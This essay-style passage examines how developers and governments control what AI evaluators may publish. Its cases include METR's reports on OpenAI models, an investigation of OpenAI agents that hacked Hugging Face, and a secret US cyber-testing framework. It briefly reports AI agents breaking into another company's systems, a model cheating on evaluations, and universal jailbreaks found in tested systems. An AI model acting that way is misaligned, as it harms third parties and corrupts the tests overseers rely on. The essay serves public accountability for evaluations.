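An evaluator with good access and enough time can reach a reliable finding, but the public learns of it only if someone publishes it. Evaluators who test unreleased models usually sign a contract with the developer, and the contract often lets the developer review the report before publication. Like Frank Snepp at the CIA, these evaluators accept review in return for access to secrets, but their reviewer is a private company with a product to sell.

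### Reading, commenting, redacting and blocking

A contract can give the developer four rights over a draft. Suppose the team from the earlier example gave a model without safeguards its 100 biology questions, and the model answered 70 correctly.

If the developer may only read the draft, it can prepare a reply or start fixing the problem, but it can't change the text. Readers lose nothing unless the team toned the draft down because it knew the developer would see it first.

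If the developer may *comment*, it can point out that the marking scheme has the wrong answer to six questions, or object that "alarming" is too strong a word, but the evaluation team decides what to change. Readers then depend on the team's willingness to refuse changes, which matters more when the developer objects to wording than when it corrects the marking scheme.

A right to *redact* lets the developer remove passages itself. Removing one of the model's dangerous answers would leave the finding intact, but removing the fact that the model had no safeguards would make the 70 per cent figure misleading. Readers can allow for removed text if they know where it was.

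A right to *block* lets the developer stop publication of a conclusion or the whole report. Each published report may be accurate, but together they give a false picture. Suppose evaluators write 20 reports, five of which describe a serious problem, and developers block four of those five. The public sees 16 reports, only one of which describes a serious problem, so the rate looks like one in 16 when it is really one in four. Readers who know about the right have to discount favorable reports even if no developer has ever used it, because they can't tell whether any developer has.

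### METR's reports on OpenAI models

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's June post about it (METR, 2026). METR and OpenAI informally understood this review as a check for confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions and did not alter its tone as a result of the review, and that it could freely publish anything based only on information that was by then public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

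That right may have covered the report's main conclusion. METR's own measurements of the model varied so much depending on how METR treated cheating that it considered none of them robust. It based its judgement that the model was not far beyond the state of the art partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared. Unless those scores were public by then, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that judgement.

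The terms were the same in November 2025, when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and sent OpenAI a draft ten days after first getting access to the model. In the published report, METR summarises OpenAI's answers to its questions about training and safety, and says it did not verify them. In one entry, METR discloses only that OpenAI shared confidential information related to METR's assumptions. Those assumptions support a forecast of the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that OpenAI's models could complete with a 50% success rate. METR's published method, which readers can follow, gave a worst case of about 13 hours by April 2026. METR then used a more cautious ceiling of 20 hours. It says the confidential information justifies this ceiling, but readers cannot check that.

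After METR published its report on GPT-5 in August 2025, Lucas Sato listed METR's redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed details of its questions to OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of this affected the conclusions. Such a list is more useful than a general assurance, though anyone who read only the report could easily have missed it.

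OpenAI does not seem to have used its power to remove embarrassing findings. It approved the statement that METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model tested in the same way. This is good evidence about OpenAI's conduct in that case, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a finding that threatened a launch.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR negotiated better terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a pilot in early 2026. None of the four companies had the right to approve the conclusions, according to *A CEO Perspective on METR's Frontier AI Risk Findings*, a commentary by Meyers, the head of a law firm.

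METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls this a meaningful improvement but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details.

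Each company could also leave silently at any point before it approved its non-public information for the report. This could have much the same effect as a right to block, because a company that expected a bad conclusion could withdraw the information supporting it, even though it couldn't remove the conclusion itself. Readers could not tell if a fifth company had joined and then left.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

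In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems working on assigned tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms they worked under in unusual detail.

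OpenAI influenced the report before writing began. It set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. They excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. An agreement on scope can keep a finding out of a report as effectively as a redaction, without leaving a gap in the text. Here, METR lists the limits, so readers can at least see them.

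METR could always describe the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed the number of times the agents' working environments had reset and some context about how one of the models had been trained and used. METR warns that it may have rounded the figures behind one chart by a method it deliberately does not describe.

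The report's first page states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The investigators had seen the redacted passages, so their assurance is more credible than one from OpenAI would be, but they couldn't vouch for information that OpenAI never showed them.

OpenAI also gave feedback beyond the redactions, and METR responded by making corrections and editing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. These changes are harder to judge than the redactions because readers can't see the earlier wording. OpenAI also drew on METR's investigation for its own report, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before both came out on 26 August.

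A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called the terms extremely restrictive and criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body with editorial independence and the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The commenter wrote that if companies won't agree to that, legislators should consider requiring it after serious incidents.

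| Case | Developer's power over the text | What readers learn about removals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Approval of the post; legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information | That OpenAI's answers appear only in summary |
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Redaction and silent exit; no approval of conclusions | Only removals that METR considered highly relevant |
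| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Same as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | A general assurance, with no list |
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information, apart from general scope and terms | A statement on the first page, and notes at many of the gaps |

### Apollo Research and UK AISI

The terms Apollo Research has agreed with developers are harder to establish. Its findings have often appeared in a developer's own system card, so the developer is both publisher and subject. These can include unfavorable findings. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of the model. But readers of a system card can't tell whether the developer left out part of what the evaluator wrote.

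When the UK AI Security Institute published its first results in May 2024, it did not name the models it had tested. In an essay on its early lessons, the institute says it protected commercial secrets at the time by giving each major company and each pre-release test a code name, and by limiting information to named staff who needed it. It was also still working out how to tell developers about findings that might affect national security. The institute doesn't say in the essay whether a developer may review or redact its reports. The essay predates February 2025, so newer agreements may settle the point. Without those terms, a reader can't tell whether a published evaluation is short because a developer objected, because the government withheld something for security reasons, or because the test itself was short.

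### The case for letting the developer see the draft

The investigation at OpenAI shows how review can correct errors. In their second draft, the investigators warned that their transcripts seemed to cover only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30 per cent. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, which covered nearly all the agents involved and partly overlapped with the earlier set. Without that exchange, METR would have published a much less complete report.

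Trade secrets are another good reason to let a developer check a report before publication. A developer that can't do so will probably share fewer secrets, and the evaluator will have less to report. METR, an outside evaluator, considers such checks very reasonable. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for developers, expects evaluators to honor confidentiality agreements, though its 2025 report left protocols for sharing findings to future work.

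An evaluator may also find a way around a model's safeguards, and publishing it before the developer has a fix would help attackers. Some results, such as a correct answer about enhancing a virus, should not be published even after the developer has fixed the model.

These reasons justify giving the developer different powers. To correct a mistake, the developer needs only a right to comment. An unpatched weakness justifies delaying publication until the developer can fix it. Trade secrets and dangerous answers can justify redacting a passage, but usually not the conclusion. Reporting that a model got 70 biology questions right reveals no laboratory method and probably no trade secret. None of the four reasons justifies a general right to approve the report.

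### The case against giving it the last word

A developer that reviews an outside evaluator's report before publication is also the subject of that report, as the CIA is when it reviews its former officers' books. Outsiders can't see what either one removes. An unfavorable report can delay a product or attract regulators, so the developer has a reason to remove more than it needs to.

The evaluator also needs the developer's permission to study its next unreleased model, so it may soften a draft without being asked. METR writes in a footnote to its August report that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. It adds that the investigators knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its substantive claims.

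METR deserves credit for the admission, and the motive it describes isn't purely selfish. If a harsh report leads every other company to refuse outside investigators, the public may learn less overall. But this reasoning applies to every report, and most strongly to the most damaging ones. An evaluator could make a series of sensible concessions and still leave readers more reassured than they should be.

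Money may matter less here than it does for paid auditors. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for these assessments but accepts access and free use of models, including about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation. METR also labels each of its reports as a partnership or as having had no company involvement. Its reports on the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are labeled as having had no company involvement, so DeepSeek presumably had no contract through which to change them. METR could do that work because outsiders can download those models, but it could not have studied OpenAI's internal transcripts without OpenAI's involvement.

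Under the present system, concern for their reputation discourages evaluators from grossly distorting their findings. If METR became known for flattering companies, its approval would be worthless to them as well as to the public. But this restraint works only if people can discover the distortion, so it does little to stop an evaluator from leaving out a paragraph or choosing a milder adjective.

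### Testing the remedies

A contract could list the only allowed grounds for redaction, such as trade secrets, personal data, unpatched weaknesses and dangerous instructions. This would rule out redacting a passage because it is embarrassing. But many of the redactions in the Hugging Face report already carry the label "IP", for intellectual property, and a company can apply that label to almost anything it hasn't published. The list would work better if the company also had to explain what a competitor could do with each redacted passage.

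An approval clause works like a licence, because a developer can block a report by never replying. If the evaluator may instead publish after, say, 20 days unless it receives a specific objection, the clause works more like a duty to notify. A fixed period would prevent a company from stalling until a launch has passed. It would have changed little in August 2026, when the longest wait METR records for OpenAI's comments on a draft was five days. It also wouldn't help an evaluator that gives in to an unreasonable objection on the first day.

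*Marked redactions.* The evaluator could show where each cut falls and give the reason in general terms. This takes little effort, and METR and OpenAI have shown that it can work. Sometimes the mark itself would reveal the secret, for example by confirming that a hidden safety filter exists. The best option then is a single general statement about redactions. The pilot's rule, under which METR mentioned only redactions it thought highly relevant, is harder to defend, because readers can't dispute METR's judgment of relevance if they don't know that something is missing.

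An independent referee, separate from the developer and the evaluator, could compare the full report with the public version and settle disputes. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee auditors, and standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor. The public could get a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator received the full one.

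A regulator with both versions could notice that a company had cut a warning, so abusing the review would be riskier for the company even if the regulator rarely looked. The referee would need technical expertise and permission to see the secrets, and both are scarce. Judge Warren offered a mediation panel in the hydrogen bomb case, but the offer failed because one side refused to negotiate over what it could print. An evaluator that had already signed a review clause would be in a weaker position to refuse mediation.

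Researchers who test a public product without the developer's permission may lose their accounts or face claims that they broke its terms of use. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted "safe harbours", which would legally protect researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. They want to do this without creating a gap in liability, presumably so that a careless auditor who leaks a model can still be held to account.

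A safe harbour against retaliation would most help researchers who have signed no agreement with the developer. An evaluator in METR's position has promised confidentiality, and the law wouldn't cancel that promise unless it included a provision to do so. It also wouldn't require the developer to invite the evaluator back. A duty to admit qualified evaluators would address the second problem more directly, because access would depend less on the contents of the evaluator's last report.

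### What the law requires

The EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly regulate what developers publish about themselves and contain much less about what an evaluator may publish.

Companies that sign the EU code give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. They also publish summaries where the public needs the information to assess or reduce serious risks, but they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The model report should include any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators should keep control over publication of their findings. A contract like METR's with OpenAI is a confidentiality obligation, so it can limit what the AI Office receives.

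The code goes further for independent researchers who get free access to a model after its release. Companies promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against those who test it and publish what they find, provided the researchers meet conditions such as not endangering public safety and following the company's procedure for reporting weaknesses. That procedure can't let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer wait is necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase a serious risk. The code already combines a fixed period with legal protection, but not for evaluators working under contract before release.

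California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These redaction rules are stricter than the one in METR's pilot, but they apply to the developer's documents. A company could disclose that an evaluator took part and still use its contract to block the evaluator's report.

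The published frameworks may not tell readers much either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices drawn largely from other high-risk industries in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest was 34 per cent. They note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

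New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly governs what developers disclose, as California's SB 53 does. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required large developers to publish their safety protocols with "appropriate redactions", for instance to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, and let state officials ask for a fuller copy. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to SB 53, so the final rule on redactions may differ.

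### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. It is unclear whether either company has set out what these evaluators may publish.

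METR's six days at OpenAI suggest what such terms would need to cover. The investigators wrote part of their first draft on OpenAI's premises and didn't have that part in their own accounts until OpenAI sent it the next morning. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves. An embedded evaluator might see far more than a visitor, including problems nobody had thought to include in the agreed questions. But someone who works at the company every day may find it harder to publish a finding the company dislikes, especially if the company can end the arrangement. The terms therefore need to state who can remove an evaluator and whether an evaluator who leaves may tell the public why.

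## Government control of AI test results

A company can end its arrangement with an embedded evaluator if it dislikes what the evaluator writes. It can't dismiss a government testing centre, but more senior officials can tell the centre to stop publishing, as White House officials reportedly did in June 2026.

### Five developers and forty evaluations

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their frontier models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements under President Biden, so CAISI could now test models from five leading developers.

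The public saw few of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to new models but did not provide for public transparency. In late 2024 the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its British counterpart. After the Trump administration renamed it CAISI, its most prominent reports were about Chinese models. One, from September 2025, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the test.

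CAISI was also short of leadership. In April a former Anthropic researcher became its director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. According to a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, some unnamed officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic.

### How a model becomes "covered"

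President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the director of the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) had 60 days to set up a five-step review of frontier models.

1. The departments develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
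2. They set a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals.

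The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public gets it. The order sets no minimum time between the two releases.

The order is less clear about who decides what. It directs the departments to determine the threshold and to share their assessments "as appropriate", then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult several other officials. This most naturally means that the director sets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as letting the director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it. Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, thought the director would also decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. On any of these readings, CAISI decides nothing. The departments need only consult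 the commerce secretary, through the head of NIST.

The order protects developers with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to a voluntary framework that the departments were to design. These requirements limit what the government may do with a company's model. The order does not forbid the government to publish test results or the framework itself, and it expressly allows some sharing with researchers. The secrecy that followed was therefore mostly the officials' choice.

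The benchmark also measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help design a virus but was mediocre at hacking would not reach the threshold, even though CAISI's work also covered biological weapons.

The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, so developers had reason to wonder what would happen if they declined to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might consider how that episode affects compliance. It also says the voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if the developer does not take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short.

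### The instruction to stop

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. They had also told it to remove its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI could continue to test models and work with other agencies.

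All of this came from people the newspaper did not name. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the whole administration was working closely together, but the article doesn't quote her confirming or denying the instruction. Later reporting supports the claim that publication stopped. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (8 November) says the centre no longer publishes its research and that Congress began asking why in August. There is less evidence about who gave the instruction and why.

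The newspaper's sources said the motive was that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. Some officials were annoyed with him because they thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had told officials it favoured preserving the centre's powers. White House advisers including David Sacks, a venture capitalist, worried that overzealous testing by anyone would slow down new models. These accounts describe a dispute over who controls evaluation, and the people losing such a dispute are the most likely to talk to reporters.

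On 26 June Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. That is a good argument for publishing those reports, but it doesn't settle whether CAISI should publish what it learns about an American company's unreleased model, which it had rarely done.

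If the halt was meant to last only until the order was in force, it should have ended in August, when the White House announced that the framework was complete. The centre was still publishing nothing in November.

### A framework for the companies that use it

The White House said on 3 August that it had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official reportedly said that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" the material to everyone just because it was unclassified.

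Officials briefed companies the next day. Firms including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before then, according to unnamed people cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three more unnamed sources, who said that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details. Under that plan, a company outside the briefing would have to decide whether to join without having read the terms.

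In a letter of 9 September posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition praised the administration's efforts on AI and asked the president to release the text. Critics came from different political camps. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) had objected in August to a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework", and the anti-authoritarian non-profit Protect Democracy went to court.

### Sixty pages, all withheld

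The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency can withhold a record only under one of the Act's exemptions, and must release any part it can reasonably separate from the protected material.

Protect Democracy filed requests with four agencies on 7 August, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, and the White House science office under Kratsios. The group sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the rules for giving access to models. It also asks for the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the same order created. The group says it does not want the classified benchmark or the threshold.

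The science office soon released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the pages showed little except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. In mid-September the two sides agreed to narrow the request to four categories of records. On 30 October the government still refused to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

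*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article from the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the government's letter and the attached index, which describes each record without revealing its contents. The government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and said it could not release any part of them.

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, the cyber information-sharing law, executive privilege |
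| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Executive privilege |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the cyber information-sharing law, confidential business information |

"Executive privilege" in the table stands for several protections, including those for communications with the president, internal deliberations and legal advice.

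The national security exemption covers only properly classified information. But the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified, and Protect Democracy relied on that remark in its complaint. The remark may have been imprecise or described only part of the text. The government may also have classified the framework afterwards, which US rules allow under certain conditions, even after someone has requested a document. The letter claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

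The other grounds for withholding the framework vary in strength. The 2015 cyber information-sharing law protects information about threats that companies give to the government, and it isn't obvious how seven pages of government rules would qualify. The privilege for internal deliberations is meant for drafts and advice, and courts generally don't let agencies use it to hide a policy they have adopted. The privilege for presidential communications is harder to overcome because it can cover final documents. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

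The earliest of the 28 messages in the index dates from 25 June, five weeks before the government completed the framework, so officials were already clearing partners without it. The government says that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists submitted to Cairncross's office. A firm that was not already a developer's customer may therefore have had little chance of selection, however useful the model would have been to it.

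### A new name

By early November CAISI had become CAISSI, and its new name included "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told AP for a story published on 8 November that the center's staff now report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) and ABC News carried the same AP story, so they don't corroborate the claim.

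The centre's second director of the year had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as its acting director. The centre had a budget of $10 million a year. Its British counterpart has about eight times as much.

Informal reporting matters because it leaves no order to challenge. If a manager mentions that the White House would rather not see a chapter in print, a CAISSI scientist may drop it, and a FOIA request would find nothing. But the AP does not report that the White House changed any finding, and it cites people who think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. That is plausible for a small office that lost two directors in a year, though outsiders still couldn't check the work of a better-funded centre if it published nothing.

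The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

### What outsiders cannot find out

| Question | What is public | What is secret |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model "covered"? | It has advanced cyber capabilities | The tests and the threshold |
| Which developers take part? | Some of those at the August briefing | Who joined, and on what terms |
| Who gets early access? | Trusted partners drawn from customer lists | Their names, and how officials choose among them |
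| What did the tests find? | Nothing from the government | The scores, and which models reached the threshold |
| What law authorises the framework? | The order cites the president's general powers | Any fuller legal analysis |

Even the types of model the framework covers are uncertain. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes it as a review of models whose developers do not make their code public, but the order contains no such limit. If this description is right, the framework leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

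A developer's own system card may fill some of the gaps. But if the card includes no government result, a reader can't tell whether the model fell below the threshold, the company declined to take part, or the government told the company to keep quiet.

### The case for secrecy

Judging by its letter and the order, the administration bases its case on national security and the confidentiality of what companies share.

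Part of the security argument is strong. A good test of offensive cyber ability contains realistic targets, perhaps with unfixed flaws. If the NSA wrote the tasks, foreign intelligence services could also learn from them which techniques the agency knows. Publication would also spoil the benchmark, as it would any set of test questions. If the threshold were public, a developer that wanted to avoid review could aim just below it.

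Secrecy protects the threshold less well than it protects the tasks, because a developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. After asking about four or five models of different strengths, the developer will have a fair idea of where the threshold is, but its competitors and the public will not.

An unfixed flaw also justifies delaying the release of AI test results. If the NSA finds that an unreleased model can break into a common type of hospital software, it has good reason to withhold the result until the software's owner has a fix, but little reason afterwards.

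One argument for keeping test results confidential is that companies take part voluntarily and could stop. They would have to show the government their models and customer lists, which rivals would like to see. The Congressional Research Service notes that participants could also face probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests, and that all this material would be a target for spies once it was in federal systems. Developers will also disclose less if they expect the government to publish their answers.

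This is a better reason for withholding the test results than for withholding the framework. The framework is a government document addressed to companies in general, and OpenAI seems unlikely to refuse to join because the public could read the rules. OpenAI publicly called for a stronger CAISI in early June, when the centre was known for publishing its assessments.

### Mistakes and favours

Two of the critics' objections would apply even if every official were honest. Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that excluded companies can't know why they were left out. The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned with technical mistakes. If the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, nobody outside the agency has the expertise and access needed to notice an error.

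Scoring errors are easy to make. Suppose the benchmark has 50 tasks and a model must solve 30 to be covered, but the scoring software rejects valid solutions to six of the tasks. A model that solves 33 tasks, including those six, would score 27, and its developer would never have to offer the government more time to examine it. Researchers often find such faults in public benchmarks after release because thousands of people use them, but only a few cleared staff would see this benchmark.

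The departments may also have too few people to look for mistakes. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the administration has cut a third of the staff at the Homeland Security cybersecurity agency and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

The other objection is favouritism. Early access to a powerful cyber model is worth money because a security company that gets one a month before its rivals can find flaws in its clients' systems first and advertise that it did. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) cites critics who warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The lawyers for Protect Democracy make the broader accusation that this administration has used regulation to reward and punish companies before.

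Nobody has published evidence that officials chose a trusted partner as a favour, and the government may well have picked the banks and utilities that most needed help. But if it had chosen its friends instead, the public record would look the same. Protecting cyber secrets doesn't require keeping the criteria for choosing partners secret, since an attacker would learn nothing new from a rule such as "operates a power grid serving more than a million people".

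Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the AP that decisions of such public consequence should be explained in public. Whether to publish the partners' names is less clear, because an attacker who knows that a certain bank has early access to a model might try to steal the login. This gives the government some reason to withhold the list for a time, though less once the model is on general sale.

### Separating the standard from the check

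The Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes in October that would keep the benchmark classified.

The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres to assess models against the standard. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, do research mainly for the government. Many of their staff hold security clearances. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The assessors would report to the government, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. The government already uses a similar arrangement to approve cloud computing services.

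NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the cybersecurity agency. The criteria would describe what a partner does, so that a water company could tell whether it qualified and could complain if it qualified but received nothing.

The research centres could catch the scoring fault in the example above, because they would run the tests themselves and might wonder why a capable model kept failing the same six tasks. The federation accepts that an extra assessor takes time and money, but thinks the cost is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, trained staff and government contracts. Time may be harder to find, since a second team would have to work during the same 30 days or before them.

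The proposal's weak point is the assessors' independence. They would depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, though not on the developers. A laboratory that gets most of its income from a department may hesitate to report that one of the department's agencies designed a bad test. Sending the assessments to Congress or an inspector general as well would help. The proposal would also leave the public without any scores. It would make the secret result more likely to be right, which is worth having, but outsiders would have to take that on trust.

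### What Britain publishes

UK AISI kept publishing results in 2026. Like the American centre, it tests models by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to demand access.

The UK AI Safety Institute's publications show that a report can be informative without explaining how to carry out an attack. In a joint report of November 2024, the institute said that the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 36 per cent of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, compared with 29 per cent for the best comparison model. Readers can learn from this how capable the model is and whether it has improved. An attacker could also learn that the model might be useful, but the report contains no exploit or instructions.

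The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined about two years of tests on more than 30 models. It reported that models could complete about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It also said that the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they had tested. The time testers needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

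The institute generally withholds private test tasks, dangerous answers and working jailbreaks. In the trends report, it also avoids ranking named models or companies. This lack of a ranking prevents attackers from learning which model took only ten minutes to break, but it also keeps a hospital choosing between that model and another from finding out.

These reports are good evidence that a government can publish overall scores and trends in cyber and biological capability without revealing dangerous methods. They also weaken the claim that publication drives companies away, since OpenAI and Anthropic kept giving the institute access to new models. They are weaker evidence about any particular result the US government is withholding, because the institute chooses what to release, and the results it kept back may be the ones most like the NSA's. It would also be hard to trace an attack to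 a published score, so a lack of known harm is only mildly reassuring.

The difference between the two countries also depends on current policy. UK AISI is part of a government department and no statute requires it to publish, so a British minister could give it the same instruction that CAISI reportedly received.

### What the EU can demand

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can require access to a general-purpose model even if the developer has not signed the code of practice.

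The EU's AI Office would normally begin by asking the developer for documents, and can talk to the developer informally before making a formal demand. It may evaluate the model itself if the documents don't show whether the developer is complying. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. Before an evaluation, it must consult a board of representatives from the member states.

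The Commission then sends the company a request that states its legal basis, reasons and deadline. It can ask for source code and for access through the company's servers or other technical means. It may also appoint outside experts to do the testing. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it, and can even restrict or recall the model.

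The EU also publishes more of its criteria than the United States does. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so anyone can argue that the threshold is too high or ask why a model is missing from the list. However, computing power is a crude measure of danger, and a secret test of hacking ability may well identify dangerous models more accurately.

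The EU AI Act gives the public no right to the results. Officials and outside experts must protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests, and they may request only data strictly necessary for assessing the risk. The Commission can publish a conclusion without breaching these duties, but they give it a lawful reason to say very little. Its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so it has hardly any track record to show how much it will publish.

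## How far the comparison holds for AI evaluations

Officials in Washington, London and Brussels are still working out how much to publish about AI tests, and people who propose rules for them often borrow from fields with older controls. The reasoning behind this borrowing is an argument by analogy:

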